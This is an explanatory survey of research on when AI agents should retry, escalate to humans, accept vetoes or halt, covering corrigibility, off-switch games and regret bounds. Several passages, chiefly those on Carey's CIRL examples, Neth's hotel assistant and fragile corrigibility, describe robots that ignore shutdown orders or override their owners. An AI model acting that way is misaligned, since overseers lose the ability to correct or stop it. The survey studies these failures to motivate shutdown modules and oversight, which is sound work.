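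This is a reason not to judge a new diagnosis only by how well it explains past failures. The billing agent might correctly conclude that the template matters, still wrongly believe there is only one fault, and rewrite the template for all 100 countries. It would then explain the 33 failures that had puzzled it but do worse on the other 67.

Fudenberg and Lanzani also find that errors are more likely to last in a closed group whose members all want the same thing. People with different preferences try different actions even if they share a wrong model, and the varied results make the error easier to find. In self-confirming equilibria, though, a better model has no advantage, because the old one already explains everything the group sees.

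### Agents that learn what people want

Some AI systems use a person's orders or behavior to infer what that person wants. If the person's real goal isn't among the goals the system considers, the system may become confident in a wrong one and stop following orders.

Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, studied this with a simulated robot. On each round, a person orders one of several actions, and the robot either obeys or does something else. The robot assumes that an action's value to the person is a weighted sum of its features, such as cost and speed. It estimates the weights from past orders and takes the action with the highest estimated value. The person sometimes gives a bad order, so a robot with the correct model does at least as well on average as one that always obeys.

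That advantage can disappear when the robot's list of features is incomplete. Suppose a self-driving car chooses among three routes, which take 20, 30 and 40 minutes, by considering only travel time. The owner orders the 30-minute route because it is the only one without a toll. The 20-minute route is best if the owner wants to arrive early, and the 40-minute route is best if the owner wants a long drive. No weight on travel time makes the 30-minute route the best choice, so the car will never take it, however often the owner asks.

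In the simulations, robots with missing features disobeyed too often and could do worse than a robot that always obeyed. Robots with extra, irrelevant features obeyed more than they needed to but still did better than the always-obedient robot. Milli and colleagues conclude that giving a robot too many features is much safer than giving it too few.

Their test for missing features relies on a property of one method of estimating the weights, *maximum likelihood*, which picks the weights that make the orders most probable. A robot that has seen only one order can nearly always find weights that explain it, so it should nearly always obey. The robot obeys its first ten orders regardless, and for each one it checks whether it would have obeyed had it seen only that order. If it often would not have, the list of features is probably incomplete, and the robot keeps obeying permanently. In simulations,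 this robot did better than one without the test when features were missing, and just as well when none were.

Adding features to the robot's model makes the robot more obedient but also weakens the test. With ten actions and nine known features, the robot can almost always find weights that explain any single order, so the test will rarely reveal that a tenth feature is missing.

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, looked at errors in the reward function itself. In CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a robot tries to serve a person whose goals it has to learn. Earlier work on the off-switch game had shown that a robot unsure of its owner's goals has a reason to accept being switched off. Carey's examples show that this reason can vanish if the programmers make a mistake.

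In the main example, the robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky action that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50. Only the owner knows which. In 10% of cases, the programmers have made a sign error, so the robot values the −50 outcome at +54. This robot prefers the risky action either way, so no order from the owner can change its decision. It ignores the order to take the safe action and then the order to shut down. In 5% of cases, the robot is faulty and the risky action is worth −50, which lowers the game's expected value by 2.5. No outcome is worth more than 2, so the expected value is negative whatever the owner does.

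Carey notes that a wrong prior would cause the same problem. For example, a robot that is certain the risky action is worth 2 will treat every order against it as a mistake by its owner. A predictive check could help. Carey's robot assumes its owner gives a random order less than 1% of the time, so the chance of two consecutive orders against the risky action should be below 1 in 40,000. Receiving two such orders would be a strong sign that the robot has misunderstood something, but a robot that only updates among its existing hypotheses cannot act on it.

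Hard-coding the robot to obey shutdown orders solves the problem in this example and raises the expected value to 0.9. The problem returns if the robot can avoid the situations in which the button works. Carey recommends a small, separately verified shutdown module that works even when the rest of the system contains serious errors, and a design that gives the robot no incentive to remove the module. A harness that can end a run without the agent's agreement follows the same principle.

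### Errors that no predictive check can find

A predictive check can't find an error that doesn't affect the predictions. In an example from Carey, a person repeatedly chooses a good action over a bad one, but the robot's software treats the two as a single action. The robot predicts that the person will choose this action and is right every time, so it passes a test like Milli and colleagues'. It then starts acting on its own and performs the bad version from then on. If the good action is shutting down, the robot will ignore shutdown orders even though it predicted them perfectly.

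Behavior can also fit more than one goal. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) analyzes a robot that sees a person take an action that is best under both the true goal and a false one. Even if the person never makes mistakes, this observation can't make the robot certain of the true goal. If the robot initially considers the two goals equally likely, and the action is the single best one under the true goal but one of two tied for best under the false goal, the robot should end up two-thirds sure of the true goal. To learn more, it needs to see the person in a situation where the two goals have different best actions.

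A wrong measure of success is harder to detect, because it makes the recorded outcomes wrong. Suppose the billing program's tests check only that each date is in the right format. The agent predicts that 90% of its patches will pass, and 90% do. Its confidence is well calibrated and no sequential test raises an alarm, yet 40% of the invoices show the wrong day. Every method that learns from recorded outcomes has this weakness, including SafeBayes, Ba's switching rule and a harness that counts failures. The machine-checked solutions to wrongly stated conjectures failed in the same way.

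Finding such an error requires checking the work in a way that doesn't depend on the original measure. A small sample can be enough if the fault is common. If 40% of the invoices have the wrong date, a person who reads ten chosen at random has a 99.4% chance of finding at least one of them. If only 1% do, the chance is about 10%. In either case, the reader has to know what the right date is to notice the error.

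## Choosing between a new strategy, a human and a halt

An agent that knows something has gone wrong has to work out what its failures are evidence of before it can choose a response. If it has been unlucky, it should try again. If its strategy is wrong, it needs another one, and if the task is impossible, it should halt. If its own judgment is impaired, it should ask someone else, because it will probably choose its next strategy badly too.

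### Four explanations for a run of failures

Suppose there is a 70% chance that the billing agent's approach to a task is sound and any failures are bad luck, a 20% chance that its strategy is wrong, an 8% chance that the task is impossible, and a 2% chance that its judgment is impaired. The table gives an invented failure rate for each case and shows how Bayesian updating changes the four probabilities as the agent keeps failing at the task.

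| Explanation | Failure rate per attempt | At the start | After 2 failures | After 5 failures | After 15 failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad luck | 40% | 70% | 33% | 4% | under 0.1% |
| Wrong strategy | 80% | 20% | 38% | 40% | 8% |
| Impossible task | 100% | 8% | 24% | 49% | 88% |
| Impaired judgment | 90% | 2% | 5% | 7% | 5% |

The probability of impaired judgment here peaks at about 7% after six failures, then falls as failures continue, because an impaired agent still succeeds one time in ten, while an impossible task always fails.

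Failures on unrelated tasks are much stronger evidence against the agent's judgment than repeated failures on one task. Luck, strategy and difficulty vary from task to task, so they would have to explain each failed task separately, while impaired judgment could explain them all. With these numbers, an agent with sound judgment fails five times in a row on about 16% of tasks, and an impaired one on about 59%. Each task with five straight failures multiplies the odds of impairment by about 3.8. Five failures on each of three unrelated tasks raise the probability of impaired judgment to about 53%, whereas 15 failures on one task leave it at about 5%.

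The 53% probability of impaired judgment assumes that the three tasks are unrelated. If there is also a 5% chance that all three depend on the same broken tool, that tool becomes the most likely explanation, at 87%, and the probability of impaired judgment drops back to 7%. Successes also count as evidence, so if the agent solved a fourth task on its first attempt, the original 53% would fall to about 19%.

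### Keeping a record across tasks

Many agents can't make this calculation because they don't remember their earlier tasks. A language model can consider only a limited amount of text at once, so long projects must run over several sessions. VentureBeat quotes Anthropic as saying that "each new session begins with no memory of what came before." An agent that fails five times in each of three sessions would put the chance that its judgment was impaired at 2% at the start of each session and 7% at the end.

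Some coding agents summarize a long session and continue from the summary. A programmer writing on slhck.info (2026) found it too hard to see what these automatic summaries had kept and dropped. An agent that writes its own summary may also leave out some of its failures.

The harness or the people who run it are better placed than the agent to keep the record. *RegenHarness* (2026) describes a harness for robots that logs the current failure, the earlier attempts, the evidence and the remaining budget before it plans another attempt. The harness can then block the robot from repeating a failed action without new evidence. To assess an agent's judgment across tasks, a harness would also have to keep the results after each task ends and record which tools and model version the agent used, so that someone could spot a shared cause of the failures.

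Each new model also makes it harder to decide which past cases are comparable. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* says that Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up tasks too early as it approached its context limit. Engineers changed the harness to compensate, but Anthropic warns that the assumptions behind such changes can become outdated as models improve. A record of Sonnet 4.5's premature stops may be a poor guide to how its successors behave. But if the designer discards the record at every release, each new model starts with none. A reasonable compromise is to give old results less weight and replace them as new ones come in.

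### When the agent should act alone

Suppose the agent has finished a patch and can either install it or leave the decision to a person. Let *G* be the gain if the patch works, *L* the loss if it doesn't, and *D* the value of deferring. If *p* is the chance that the patch works, installing it is worth *pG* − (1 − *p*)*L* on average. The agent should install it without asking only if that is more than *D*, which means

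*p* > (*D* + *L*) / (*G* + *L*).

If *G* is 10, *L* is 10 and *D* is 5, the threshold is 75%. If a bad patch would send wrong invoices to every customer, raising *L* to 1,000, the threshold is 99.5%.

Few agents could show that they meet the higher threshold, because an agent would need about 600 successes in a row before anyone could be 95% sure that it fails less than 0.5% of the time. This difficulty supports the simpler rule in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), which is that an agent asks a human before every irreversible action, however confident it is. The agent also asks when its confidence is too low or the action would exceed its spending limit.

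The designer also has to estimate the costs. For example, *D* would be 5 if a person had a 70% chance of earning the gain of 10 and their time cost 2. For content moderation, *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026) estimates the cost of an undetected error from the business a company would lose when customers left, and weighs it against the cost of human review.

In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) derive a special case of the formula in which a correct decision incurs no loss. The threshold is then 1 minus the ratio of the loss from escalating to the loss from an error, so it is 75% if an error is four times as bad as escalating. They also prove that a consistent bias in the agent's confidence shifts the threshold by the same amount. With a 75% threshold, an agent that is always 20 points too confident will act alone when its real chance of success is only 55%.

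They then estimated the thresholds that eight language models use in practice. The models made predictions, such as whether a guest would cancel a hotel booking, and could act on each one or escalate it. Each prompt included a statistical rule of thumb and its accuracy. GPT-5-mini escalated half the time when the accuracy was about 53%, while GPT-5-nano did so at 91%. Llama 3.3 70B escalated so often that its estimated threshold was above 100%. Neither a model's size nor its family predicted its threshold.

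Telling the models the costs helped some of them. When the prompt said that a wrong answer cost four times as much as escalating, GPT-5-mini's share of correct decisions about whether to escalate rose from 65% to 76%, and to 87% when it also reasoned for longer. Qwen3.5-9B improved only from 62% to 64%, but reached 79% when it could reason first. A designer therefore can't assume that a model will apply the right threshold just because the prompt states the costs.

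### Whether to try once more

If the tests catch a bad patch before anyone installs it, a failed attempt wastes only time, so the agent can reasonably try ideas that are much less than 75% likely to work.

To apply this to the four explanations, suppose that success earns 10 points, each attempt loses 1, and asking a person loses 2. The person can do 70% of the tasks that are possible. A new strategy works 60% of the time if the old one was wrong, 20% if it was sound, and 10% if the agent's judgment is impaired. The table shows the average number of points each next step earns, given that the agent can still ask or halt if another attempt fails.

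| Record so far | Persist | New strategy | Ask a person | Halt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One failure | 4.8 | 4.4 | 4.0 | 0 |
| Five failures on one task | 1.2 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0 |
| Fifteen failures on one task | −0.8 | −0.5 | −1.1 | 0 |
| Five failures on each of three unrelated tasks | 2.8 | 3.2 | 3.3 | 0 |

After five failures on one task, the agent should try a new strategy, even though the strategy has only a 25% chance of working. After 15, it should halt, because the task is probably impossible for a person too. When the 15 failures are spread over three tasks, asking a person is slightly better, since the agent's next idea is less likely to work and a person is more likely to be able to help. Some of these margins are small. If the penalty for each attempt were 1.5 instead of 1, the agent should ask a person after five failures on one task.

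Repeating the same approach can still be worthwhile when the outcome depends heavily on chance. In *If at First You Don't Succeed, Backtrack* (2026), a detector predicted when a robot arm was about to fail, and the arm then backed up and tried again under the same control model. This cut failure rates by 19–48% on a set of long tasks. The retries may have differed from the original attempts, though, because the arm returned only roughly to its earlier position and nearby objects may have moved.

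A retry can also do harm that the tests don't catch. If the billing agent loses its connection while sending invoices, it may be unclear whether they went out, and retrying could bill customers twice. *Recoverability as a System Primitive for Long-Horizon AI Agents* (2026) uses a similar case, in which a write to an outside system may or may not have gone through, to show why a harness shouldn't choose a response based only on the type of failure.

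Sometimes the agent's best next step is to gather information. Suppose it is 60% sure that a patch is good. Installing a good patch gains 10 (*G*), installing a bad one loses 10 (*L*), and deferring is worth 5 (*D*), so installing the patch now is worth 2 on average. The agent could first run a check that passes 90% of good patches and 20% of bad ones. If the patch passes, the agent becomes 87% sure of it and should install it. Otherwise, it should defer. This plan is worth 6.5 on average, 1.5 more than deferring immediately, so the agent should run the check if the time and resources it uses are worth less than 1.5. A check that passes 70% of good patches and 50% of bad ones would not help, because even a pass would leave the agent only 68% sure, and it would defer whatever the result.

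### Interrupting people, and what to do when nobody answers

How much a question burdens someone depends on what they are doing. In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, Horvitz describes LookOut, an early Microsoft assistant that read incoming email and offered to schedule meetings. LookOut estimated the probability that the user wanted help. It did nothing if the probability was below a lower threshold, acted if it was above an upper one, and asked if it was in between.

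Suppose that acting is worth 10 if the user wants help and −10 if not, asking first is worth 8 or −1, and staying silent is worth 0. The assistant should then ask whenever the probability that the user wants help is between 11% and 82%. If the user is busy and asking is worth 3 less in either case, that range shrinks to between 44% and 55%. The assistant then stays silent in some cases where it would have asked, and acts without asking in others.

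If the user didn't reply, LookOut waited, apologized and disappeared. It waited longer if it estimated that the user was likely to want help. Treating silence as a no is a sensible default when doing nothing is harmless. When LookOut couldn't work out the time of a meeting, it sometimes showed the user the right week instead of guessing. An agent that doubts its judgment can likewise do the part of a task it is sure of and leave the rest.

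When nobody is available and halting does no harm, the alternative to acting alone is worth 0 instead of 5. The chance of success needed to justify acting alone then falls from 75% to 50% if a failure is worth −10, but only from 99.5% to 99.0% if it is worth −1,000. An overseer's absence therefore does little to justify taking a large risk. If the work can wait, the agent can send a message, pause and resume when someone approves.

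Halting midway can do harm. Suppose the billing agent has converted half the dates in a database, and stopping now would leave two incompatible formats, a loss of 4. With nobody to ask, *D* is −4. If failure would mean a loss of 10, the agent should continue when its chance of success is above 30%. A designer can avoid much of this harm by having the agent work on a copy or save a state it can return to.

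The agent may also be able to continue in a less ambitious way. *Finishing the Task Is Not Enough* (2026) distinguishes between *escalation*, which passes a problem to someone else, and *fallback*, which still moves the task forward. In one of its examples, an agent that registers emergency patients runs into a failure and proposes taking the patient's name verbally and storing the registration data locally. The paper counts this as fallback, but not reassuring the patient about the wait, because that doesn't help complete the registration.

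### Escalation as an optimal-stopping problem

An agent can work a little longer before deciding whether to ask for help or finish alone, which gives it more evidence for the decision. Mathematicians call this kind of timing decision an *optimal-stopping problem*. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026) analyzes it for a small language model that can hand a question to a stronger model partway through writing its own answer.

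The small model's *belief state* is the probability that its finished answer will be correct, given the signals so far. One signal is the small model's uncertainty about the next token. Using past runs with known outcomes, a separate statistical model learns how the signals relate to success.

At the last step, the small model should escalate if its belief is below *q* − γ/*L*, where *q* is the stronger model's chance of being right, γ is the penalty for escalating and *L* is the loss from a wrong answer. This is the earlier threshold in different symbols. If *q* is 90%, γ is 0.15 and *L* is 1, the threshold is 75%.

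Before the last step, the decision to escalate also depends on the value of waiting. On average, the next signal leaves the small model's belief unchanged, but waiting can still help because the model can decide whether to escalate after receiving that signal. Shaikh proves that the best policy is to escalate when the belief falls to a threshold set for each step. The proof assumes that the signals are independent once the outcome is fixed, which isn't true of real text.

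The thresholds can rise or fall over time. In a simulation with 40 low-cost steps, they stayed between 2% and 8% until the last step, when they jumped to 75%. This policy escalated 40% of the questions and got 96% right. A shortsighted rule that only compared escalating now with finishing alone escalated 62% at the first step. It cost more and got 93% right.

Shaikh also proves that, at the shortsighted rule's threshold, inaccurate beliefs increase the average loss by at most *L* times the average gap between the model's belief and the true probability. Because the gap is measured case by case, good calibration alone doesn't make it small. In the simulation, Shaikh gave 30% of the failing runs the same signals as successful ones. Accuracy fell from 95% to 86%, and the model escalated less often because more of its failures looked like successes.

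In a test with two real coding models, escalating partway through an answer achieved about 75% accuracy with 30% less computation than waiting for the small model to finish. But the test used one fixed threshold, so the theory's changing thresholds have been tried only in simulation. The theory also assumes that the stronger model is equally reliable on every question, but it failed on 43 of the 97 tasks that the small model got wrong. A human overseer may be no better at the tasks an agent fails, and is usually more expensive to ask. If γ rose from 0.15 to 0.5, the final threshold would fall from 75% to 40%.

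### The off-switch game

An agent can also propose an action and let a person veto it. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines when an agent has a reason to allow this. The robot in the game can act, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for a person to approve it or switch the robot off. The robot's goal is to do what is best for the person, but it isn't sure what that is.

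Suppose an action is worth +10 with a probability of 60% and −10 otherwise. Taking it is worth 2 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the person always knows whether the action is good, the bad outcome never happens and proposing it is worth 6. If the person answers wrongly a fifth of the time, proposing it is worth

0.6 × 0.8 × 10 − 0.4 × 0.2 × 10 = 4,

which is still twice as much as acting alone.

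Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the person decides perfectly, proposing is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. The robot has a reason to defer only because it is uncertain. If it is certain the action is worth +10, it gains nothing by asking a person who decides perfectly, and loses 2 on average by asking one who errs a fifth of the time.

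In this example, an agent that leans toward acting should ask whenever the person is less likely to be wrong than it is. An overconfident agent will ask too rarely. If it is 95% sure of an action that has only a 60% chance of being good, it will calculate that acting is worth 9 and asking is worth 7.5, when acting is really worth 2 and asking is worth 4. Mounting failures should make the agent less sure, and so more willing to accept a veto.

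Designers should match an agent's uncertainty to its evidence rather than make it as uncertain as possible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot was most useful when the two matched, and that extra uncertainty made it more willing to wait but less valuable. Some people also shouldn't have a veto. In their example, a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the child an off switch.

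The result also doesn't apply to agents that are no longer uncertain about their goals. *The Veto Variable* (2026) conjectures that settled goals are normal, though it offers no proof and acknowledges rival views.

### Overseers who make mistakes or know less

Even a small chance of human error can remove a confident agent's reason to defer. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, considers an assistant that may book a hotel for its user. The hotel's value to the user is equally likely to be anything from −10 to 90, so the assistant is 90% sure that the user would like it. Booking without asking is worth 40 on average, and asking a user who never makes mistakes is worth 40.5. If the user's answer is wrong more than about 1.2% of the time, the assistant does better on average by booking without asking.

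That figure is so low because a bad hotel does little harm. The calculation changes when a mistake would do a lot. Suppose an agent is 90% sure that an action would gain 10, but the action would lose 1,000 if the agent is wrong. Acting alone is then worth −91 on average. Asking a person is better than halting only if the person is wrong less than about 8% of the time, because even a rare mistaken approval does so much damage.

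Neth also distinguishes deferring, where the agent follows the user's answer, from merely listening, where it can still ignore the answer. If the user's answers are wrong 2% of the time, the hotel assistant would be willing to hear the answer but would book the room regardless. Whether it defers depends on its initial beliefs, which may be as hard for a designer to get right as its goals. This is another reason to let the harness enforce a refusal.

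The off-switch game also lasts only one round and assumes that human feedback takes no time or effort. *CIRL corrigibility is fragile* shows what can happen without these assumptions. If a person rejects one action by telling the agent to shut down, but 99 rounds remain, the agent may do better by staying on and proposing something else. Letting the person also reply "wait" largely solves this problem, because an order to shut down then means that no other action is worth trying. A person who rejects the billing agent's patch should likewise be able to say whether it should try another approach or stop work. A household robot that asked permission before touching every mug would be safe but nearly useless, so when feedback takes time or effort, the best agent sometimes acts without asking.

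A person may also lack information that the agent has. In an example from *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024), an assistant has code for deleting files. Only the assistant knows whether the code was written for the old or the new version of the operating system, and only the user knows which version is installed. Both versions are equally likely. Running code that matches the installed version has a payoff of 3 on the old version and 5 on the new one. Old code fails harmlessly on the new version, for a payoff of -1, but new code crashes the computer on the old version, for a payoff of -5.

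If the assistant always asks, the user does best to approve on the new version and refuse on the old one, which is worth 1 on average. If the assistant instead runs old code without asking and asks only about new code, the average rises to 1.75. The user is perfectly rational in both cases but knows too little to judge every proposal well.

Garber and colleagues prove that if one side knows everything the other knows, that side can make all the decisions without any loss. The same is true if the other side can pass on everything it has observed. An agent that gives its overseer a complete account of its attempts can therefore leave the decision to that person, if they can understand the account. A partial account is less dependable. In some cases, under the best policy, an agent with limited communication defers less often than one with none.

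## What regret bounds guarantee for agents that drop a strategy or ask for help

The billing agent needed estimates of how often persisting, asking and halting would each work in order to choose between them. A *regret bound* can hold without such estimates, because it is a proven limit on how far an agent can fall behind a reference policy while it is still finding out what works. Mathematicians usually look for *sublinear* regret, which grows more slowly than the number of attempts. For example, if the limit after *n* attempts is 2√*n*, the agent can fall behind by at most 20 in total over 100 attempts (0.2 per attempt) and 200 over 10,000 attempts (0.02 per attempt). Its average performance therefore approaches that of the reference policy.

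Whether anyone can prove such a bound depends mostly on whether the agent can recover from its mistakes.

### Dropping a strategy when mistakes are recoverable

Suppose the billing agent has a long series of similar bugs to fix and several strategies for fixing them. Each attempt earns a score between 0 and 1. Some strategies improve with practice, so a poor early record may mean that a strategy is bad or only that the agent has hardly used it.

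*Regret Balancing for Bandit and RL Model Selection* (Abbasi-Yadkori, Pacchiano and Phan, 2020) proposes that the agent estimate how much it has lost by using each strategy so far, then use the one with the smallest estimated loss. A strategy can have a small estimated loss because it works well or because the agent has rarely tried it, and either is a good reason to try it next.

The agent can't measure these losses because it doesn't know the best possible average score. It estimates that score by taking each strategy's average, adding an allowance for the regret that the best strategy might have built up by then, and using the highest result. Suppose the total allowance after *n* attempts is √*n*, and the agent has tried strategies A and B 100 times each, averaging 0.45 and 0.72. The allowance is then 10, or 0.10 per attempt, so the agent estimates the best possible average at 0.82. Its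 estimated total loss is 37 for A (82 − 45) and 10 for B (82 − 72).

The agent then uses B until B's estimated loss matches A's, which takes about 820 more attempts. By the time the agent has used B for 10,000 attempts, it has used A for only about 360. It never drops A but returns to it less and less often.

Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues prove that the agent's total regret is at most the number of strategies times the largest allowance. This holds only if the allowance correctly limits the best strategy's regret, and designers seldom know such a limit. They also show that, in general, no method can nearly match the best strategy without knowing such a limit or being able to try the underlying actions directly.

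*Regret Bound Balancing and Elimination for Model Selection in Bandits and RL* (Pacchiano, Dann and colleagues, 2020) relaxes this requirement. The designer gives each strategy its own regret limit, and some limits may be wrong. The agent spreads its attempts so that the limits of the remaining strategies stay about equal, and it drops any strategy whose record shows that it has exceeded its limit.

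Suppose A and B have now made 400 attempts each, with the same averages as before and a sampling error of 0.07. If A is within its limit, it falls short of the best possible average by at most 0.10 per attempt, so the best possible average is at most 0.45 + 0.10 + 0.07 = 0.62. But B's average implies that the best possible average is at least 0.72 − 0.07 = 0.65. A must therefore have exceeded its limit, so the agent drops it.

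The agent can't eliminate A merely for scoring lower than B. If A's limit had allowed a shortfall of 0.20, the best possible average could have been as high as 0.72, and the agent would have kept A. This protects strategies that take a long time to learn. The protection is temporary because a limit such as 2√*n* allows less regret per attempt as attempts accumulate. With that limit and the same averages, the agent could drop A once each strategy had made about 320 attempts. Wald's test needed far fewer attempts, but it required the designer to know how often right and wrong diagnoses each succeed.

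With high probability, the agent never drops a strategy that stays within its limit. Its total regret is at most a multiple of the best correct limit. If all the limits are correct, this multiple is roughly the number of strategies, so an agent with ten strategies might lose ten times as much as one that knew which to use. The multiple can be larger when some limits are wrong.

The proof assumes that at least one strategy stays within its limit. If none does, the agent may keep the least bad one indefinitely, much as a Bayesian agent settles on the closest of several false hypotheses. The proof also assumes that scores fall between 0 and 1, so no single attempt can lose more than 1. This assumption is reasonable for patches the agent tests on a copy of the billing program, but not for a command that might delete the customer database.

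### Heaven or Hell

A *trap* is a state from which the agent cannot recover. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) gives a simple example. An agent earns 1 per round as long as it takes action *a*, but if it ever takes action *b*, it earns 0 forever. In a second environment, the two actions are swapped. An agent that doesn't know which environment it is in can't do well in both. Even if it chooses by tossing a coin, it has a 50% chance of earning 0 forever.

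*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) calls this the "Heaven or Hell" problem. The billing agent would face this problem if it found two undocumented maintenance commands, one that repairs every invoice and one that permanently deletes them. If nothing in its experience distinguishes the commands, no learning method can make its first choice safe.

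Counting failures doesn't help when the first failure is a disaster. Regret balancing would make that disaster more likely, since it favors strategies the agent has rarely tried. Kosoy points out that algorithms designed to have sublinear regret in a wide range of environments eventually enter every trap they encounter, because they learn by trying everything.

Most research on regret avoids the problem by assuming there are no traps, or that the environment resets after each episode. The second assumption holds for a coding agent whose harness restores a clean copy of the program after every run. It fails once the agent can send emails, move money or change the only copy of a file.

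Some regret bounds also hide the harm done by traps, because they compare the agent with the best policy from whatever state the agent has reached. As Plaut and colleagues note, an agent in Hell then counts as successful, because every action there is equally bad. A designer who wants protection against traps needs a bound that compares the agent with a policy that starts from the same initial state and then visits the states its own actions lead to.

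### Delegating when the hypotheses disagree

Kosoy's agent avoids the dilemma by occasionally letting an advisor, who serves as its mentor, act in its place. The agent then sees what the advisor did and what happened next.

The agent starts with a finite list of hypotheses. Each one describes both how the environment works and how likely the advisor is to take each action in each state. The agent proceeds as follows:

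1. At the start of each interval, it picks a hypothesis at random, in proportion to its current probability, and plans the actions that would be best if that hypothesis were true.
2. Before each action, it checks every hypothesis still in play. If any of them says that the advisor would never take that action in the present state, the agent delegates. Otherwise, it acts alone.
3. It updates the probabilities with Bayes' rule and discards any hypothesis whose probability falls below a threshold.

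The advisor never enters traps, so any action the advisor might take is safe. The agent doesn't know which hypothesis about the advisor is true, but if the advisor might take an action under all of them, it might take that action under the true one, so the action is safe.

Suppose the billing agent has two hypotheses about the maintenance commands. Under the first, the advisor sometimes runs the first command but never the second. Under the second, the advisor sometimes runs the second command but never the first. Each command is forbidden under one hypothesis, so the agent delegates. The advisor runs the first command, which rules out the second hypothesis, and the agent can run that command on its own from then on. The agent has solved the Heaven or Hell problem by delegating once. If the advisor could also run a harmless command that only lists the invoices under both hypotheses, the agent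 could have run that one without asking.

The agent asks few questions because each one is informative. When it delegates instead of taking its preferred action, some hypotheses imply that the advisor might well take that action and others imply that the advisor never would, so the agent learns something about which hypothesis is true from what the advisor does. With a finite list of hypotheses, the agent has only limited uncertainty to resolve, so it eventually runs out of such questions.

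Kosoy gives later rewards less weight, so only a certain number of rounds, the *horizon*, matters much. Regret grows no faster than the ¾ power of the horizon, and the number of delegations no faster than the ¼ power. Leaving out constants, the upper bounds are a regret of 1,000 and 10 delegations for a horizon of 10,000 rounds, rising to 1 million and 100 for a horizon of 100 million. The bound on average loss per round therefore falls from 10% to 1% of the maximum reward, and the bound on delegations falls from one in 1,000 rounds to one in a million.

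The advisor only has to avoid traps and have some minimum chance of taking a best action in every state, so it doesn't have to be very good at the task. The agent learns from its own experience which of the safe actions works best, so it can eventually perform much better than its advisor, whereas an agent that always delegated would be safe but might never do well.

When the agent discards unlikely hypotheses, it might discard the true one. With ten hypotheses and a threshold of 0.1%, the chance of this is at most 0.9%. But without a threshold, one far-fetched hypothesis could keep the agent delegating for a very long time. The proof also requires the true hypothesis to be on the list and the numbers of states and actions to be finite, but the billing agent may never see exactly the same state twice.

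### Small risks over many steps

An agent with a low average risk of catastrophe per step can still have a high risk overall. If it avoids catastrophe with a probability of 99.9% at each step, its chance of getting through 1,000 steps is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. To have a 99% chance, it would need about 99.999% at each step.

For this reason, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, multiply the agent's chances of avoiding catastrophe at each step to get its overall chance. The agent's regret is the mentor's overall chance minus its own. They want this regret to approach zero as the number of steps grows, which is much more demanding than sublinear regret.

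In this model, the agent can ask at any step what the mentor would do, and the mentor's answers are its only source of information. The agent never sees the probability of catastrophe, because in reality people find out only whether a disaster happened.

The agent can't ask about every situation, so it has to reuse answers. Plaut and colleagues assume *local generalization*, which means that an action the mentor chose in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar situation as what the mentor would choose there. The difference in safety is at most a constant *L* times the distance between the two situations. If *L* is 0.1 and the distance is 0.05, reusing the answer adds at most half a percentage point to the risk.

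Plaut and colleagues prove that, even with this assumption, if an agent asks for help on an ever smaller share of its steps, its worst-case regret approaches 1. In that case, the agent is almost certain to cause a catastrophe that its mentor would certainly have avoided.

The proof represents each situation as a number between 0 and 1 and divides that range into many small sections. Each section has one right action and one slightly dangerous one, and learning which is which in one section doesn't help in the others. Suppose there are 10,000 sections, *L* is 1, and the agent asks 1,000 questions over a million steps. At least 90% of the sections contain no question, so the agent has to guess there and is wrong about half the time. A wrong guess has only a 0.0025% chance of causing a catastrophe on average, but the agent makes about 450,000 wrong guesses, so its chance of avoiding a catastrophe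 entirely is about 1 in 77,000.

The agent can do much better if the mentor follows a rule that is simple enough to learn. One measure of simplicity is the *VC dimension* of a class of rules, which is the largest number of situations for which the rules can produce every possible combination of yes and no answers. Rules that approve every refund below some amount have a VC dimension of 1, because no such rule could approve a refund of $80 and reject one of $50. In the 10,000 sections, by contrast, every combination of answers is possible.

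Plaut and colleagues prove that regret and the share of steps on which the agent asks for help can both approach zero if the VC dimension is finite and the agent's situations aren't too concentrated in a small part of the range of possible situations. If an adversary can choose every situation, the proof instead requires a finite *Littlestone dimension*, a stricter measure of simplicity.

The algorithm has two parts. The first learns to predict the mentor's choices. It gives each candidate rule a weight, has the agent ask the mentor at randomly chosen steps, and lowers the weight of every rule that predicted the wrong action. The second part checks the predicted action before the agent takes it. It finds the most similar past situation in which the agent asked and the mentor took that same action, and if that situation is too different from the current one, the agent asks the mentor again.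 The learning part keeps wrong predictions rare, and the check keeps the added risk small when the agent does act on one, because the mentor has taken the same action in a similar situation.

### From avoiding catastrophe to doing the job

An agent can avoid most catastrophes by doing nothing, so safety alone doesn't make it useful. In their 2025 paper, Plaut and colleagues prove that an agent can also earn nearly as much reward as its mentor. They start the agent and the mentor in the same state, let them act separately, and compare their total rewards. If the mentor reaches a state with permanently high reward and the agent gets stuck in one with low reward, the agent's regret grows at every later step.

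The proof has three steps. The first starts with an ordinary learning algorithm that receives the right answer every time, and shows that it still works if it receives only a random sample of the answers. The second adds the rule about asking for help in unfamiliar situations, which makes the algorithm safe. The third shows that any algorithm with a sufficiently general safety guarantee must also earn a good reward.

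The last step is surprising, since an agent can be safe while doing nothing. It works because the agent never sees the probabilities of catastrophe, so its guarantee has to hold for every definition of catastrophe that satisfies local generalization. One such definition treats drifting away from the states the mentor would have reached as a catastrophe, and an idle agent would fail by that definition.

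Plaut and colleagues split the lost reward into the loss from being in worse states than the mentor would have reached and the loss from taking worse actions in those states. Over *T* steps, the total loss is at most *T* + 1 times the regret in the catastrophe problem, so if that regret approaches zero, the average reward lost per step does too.

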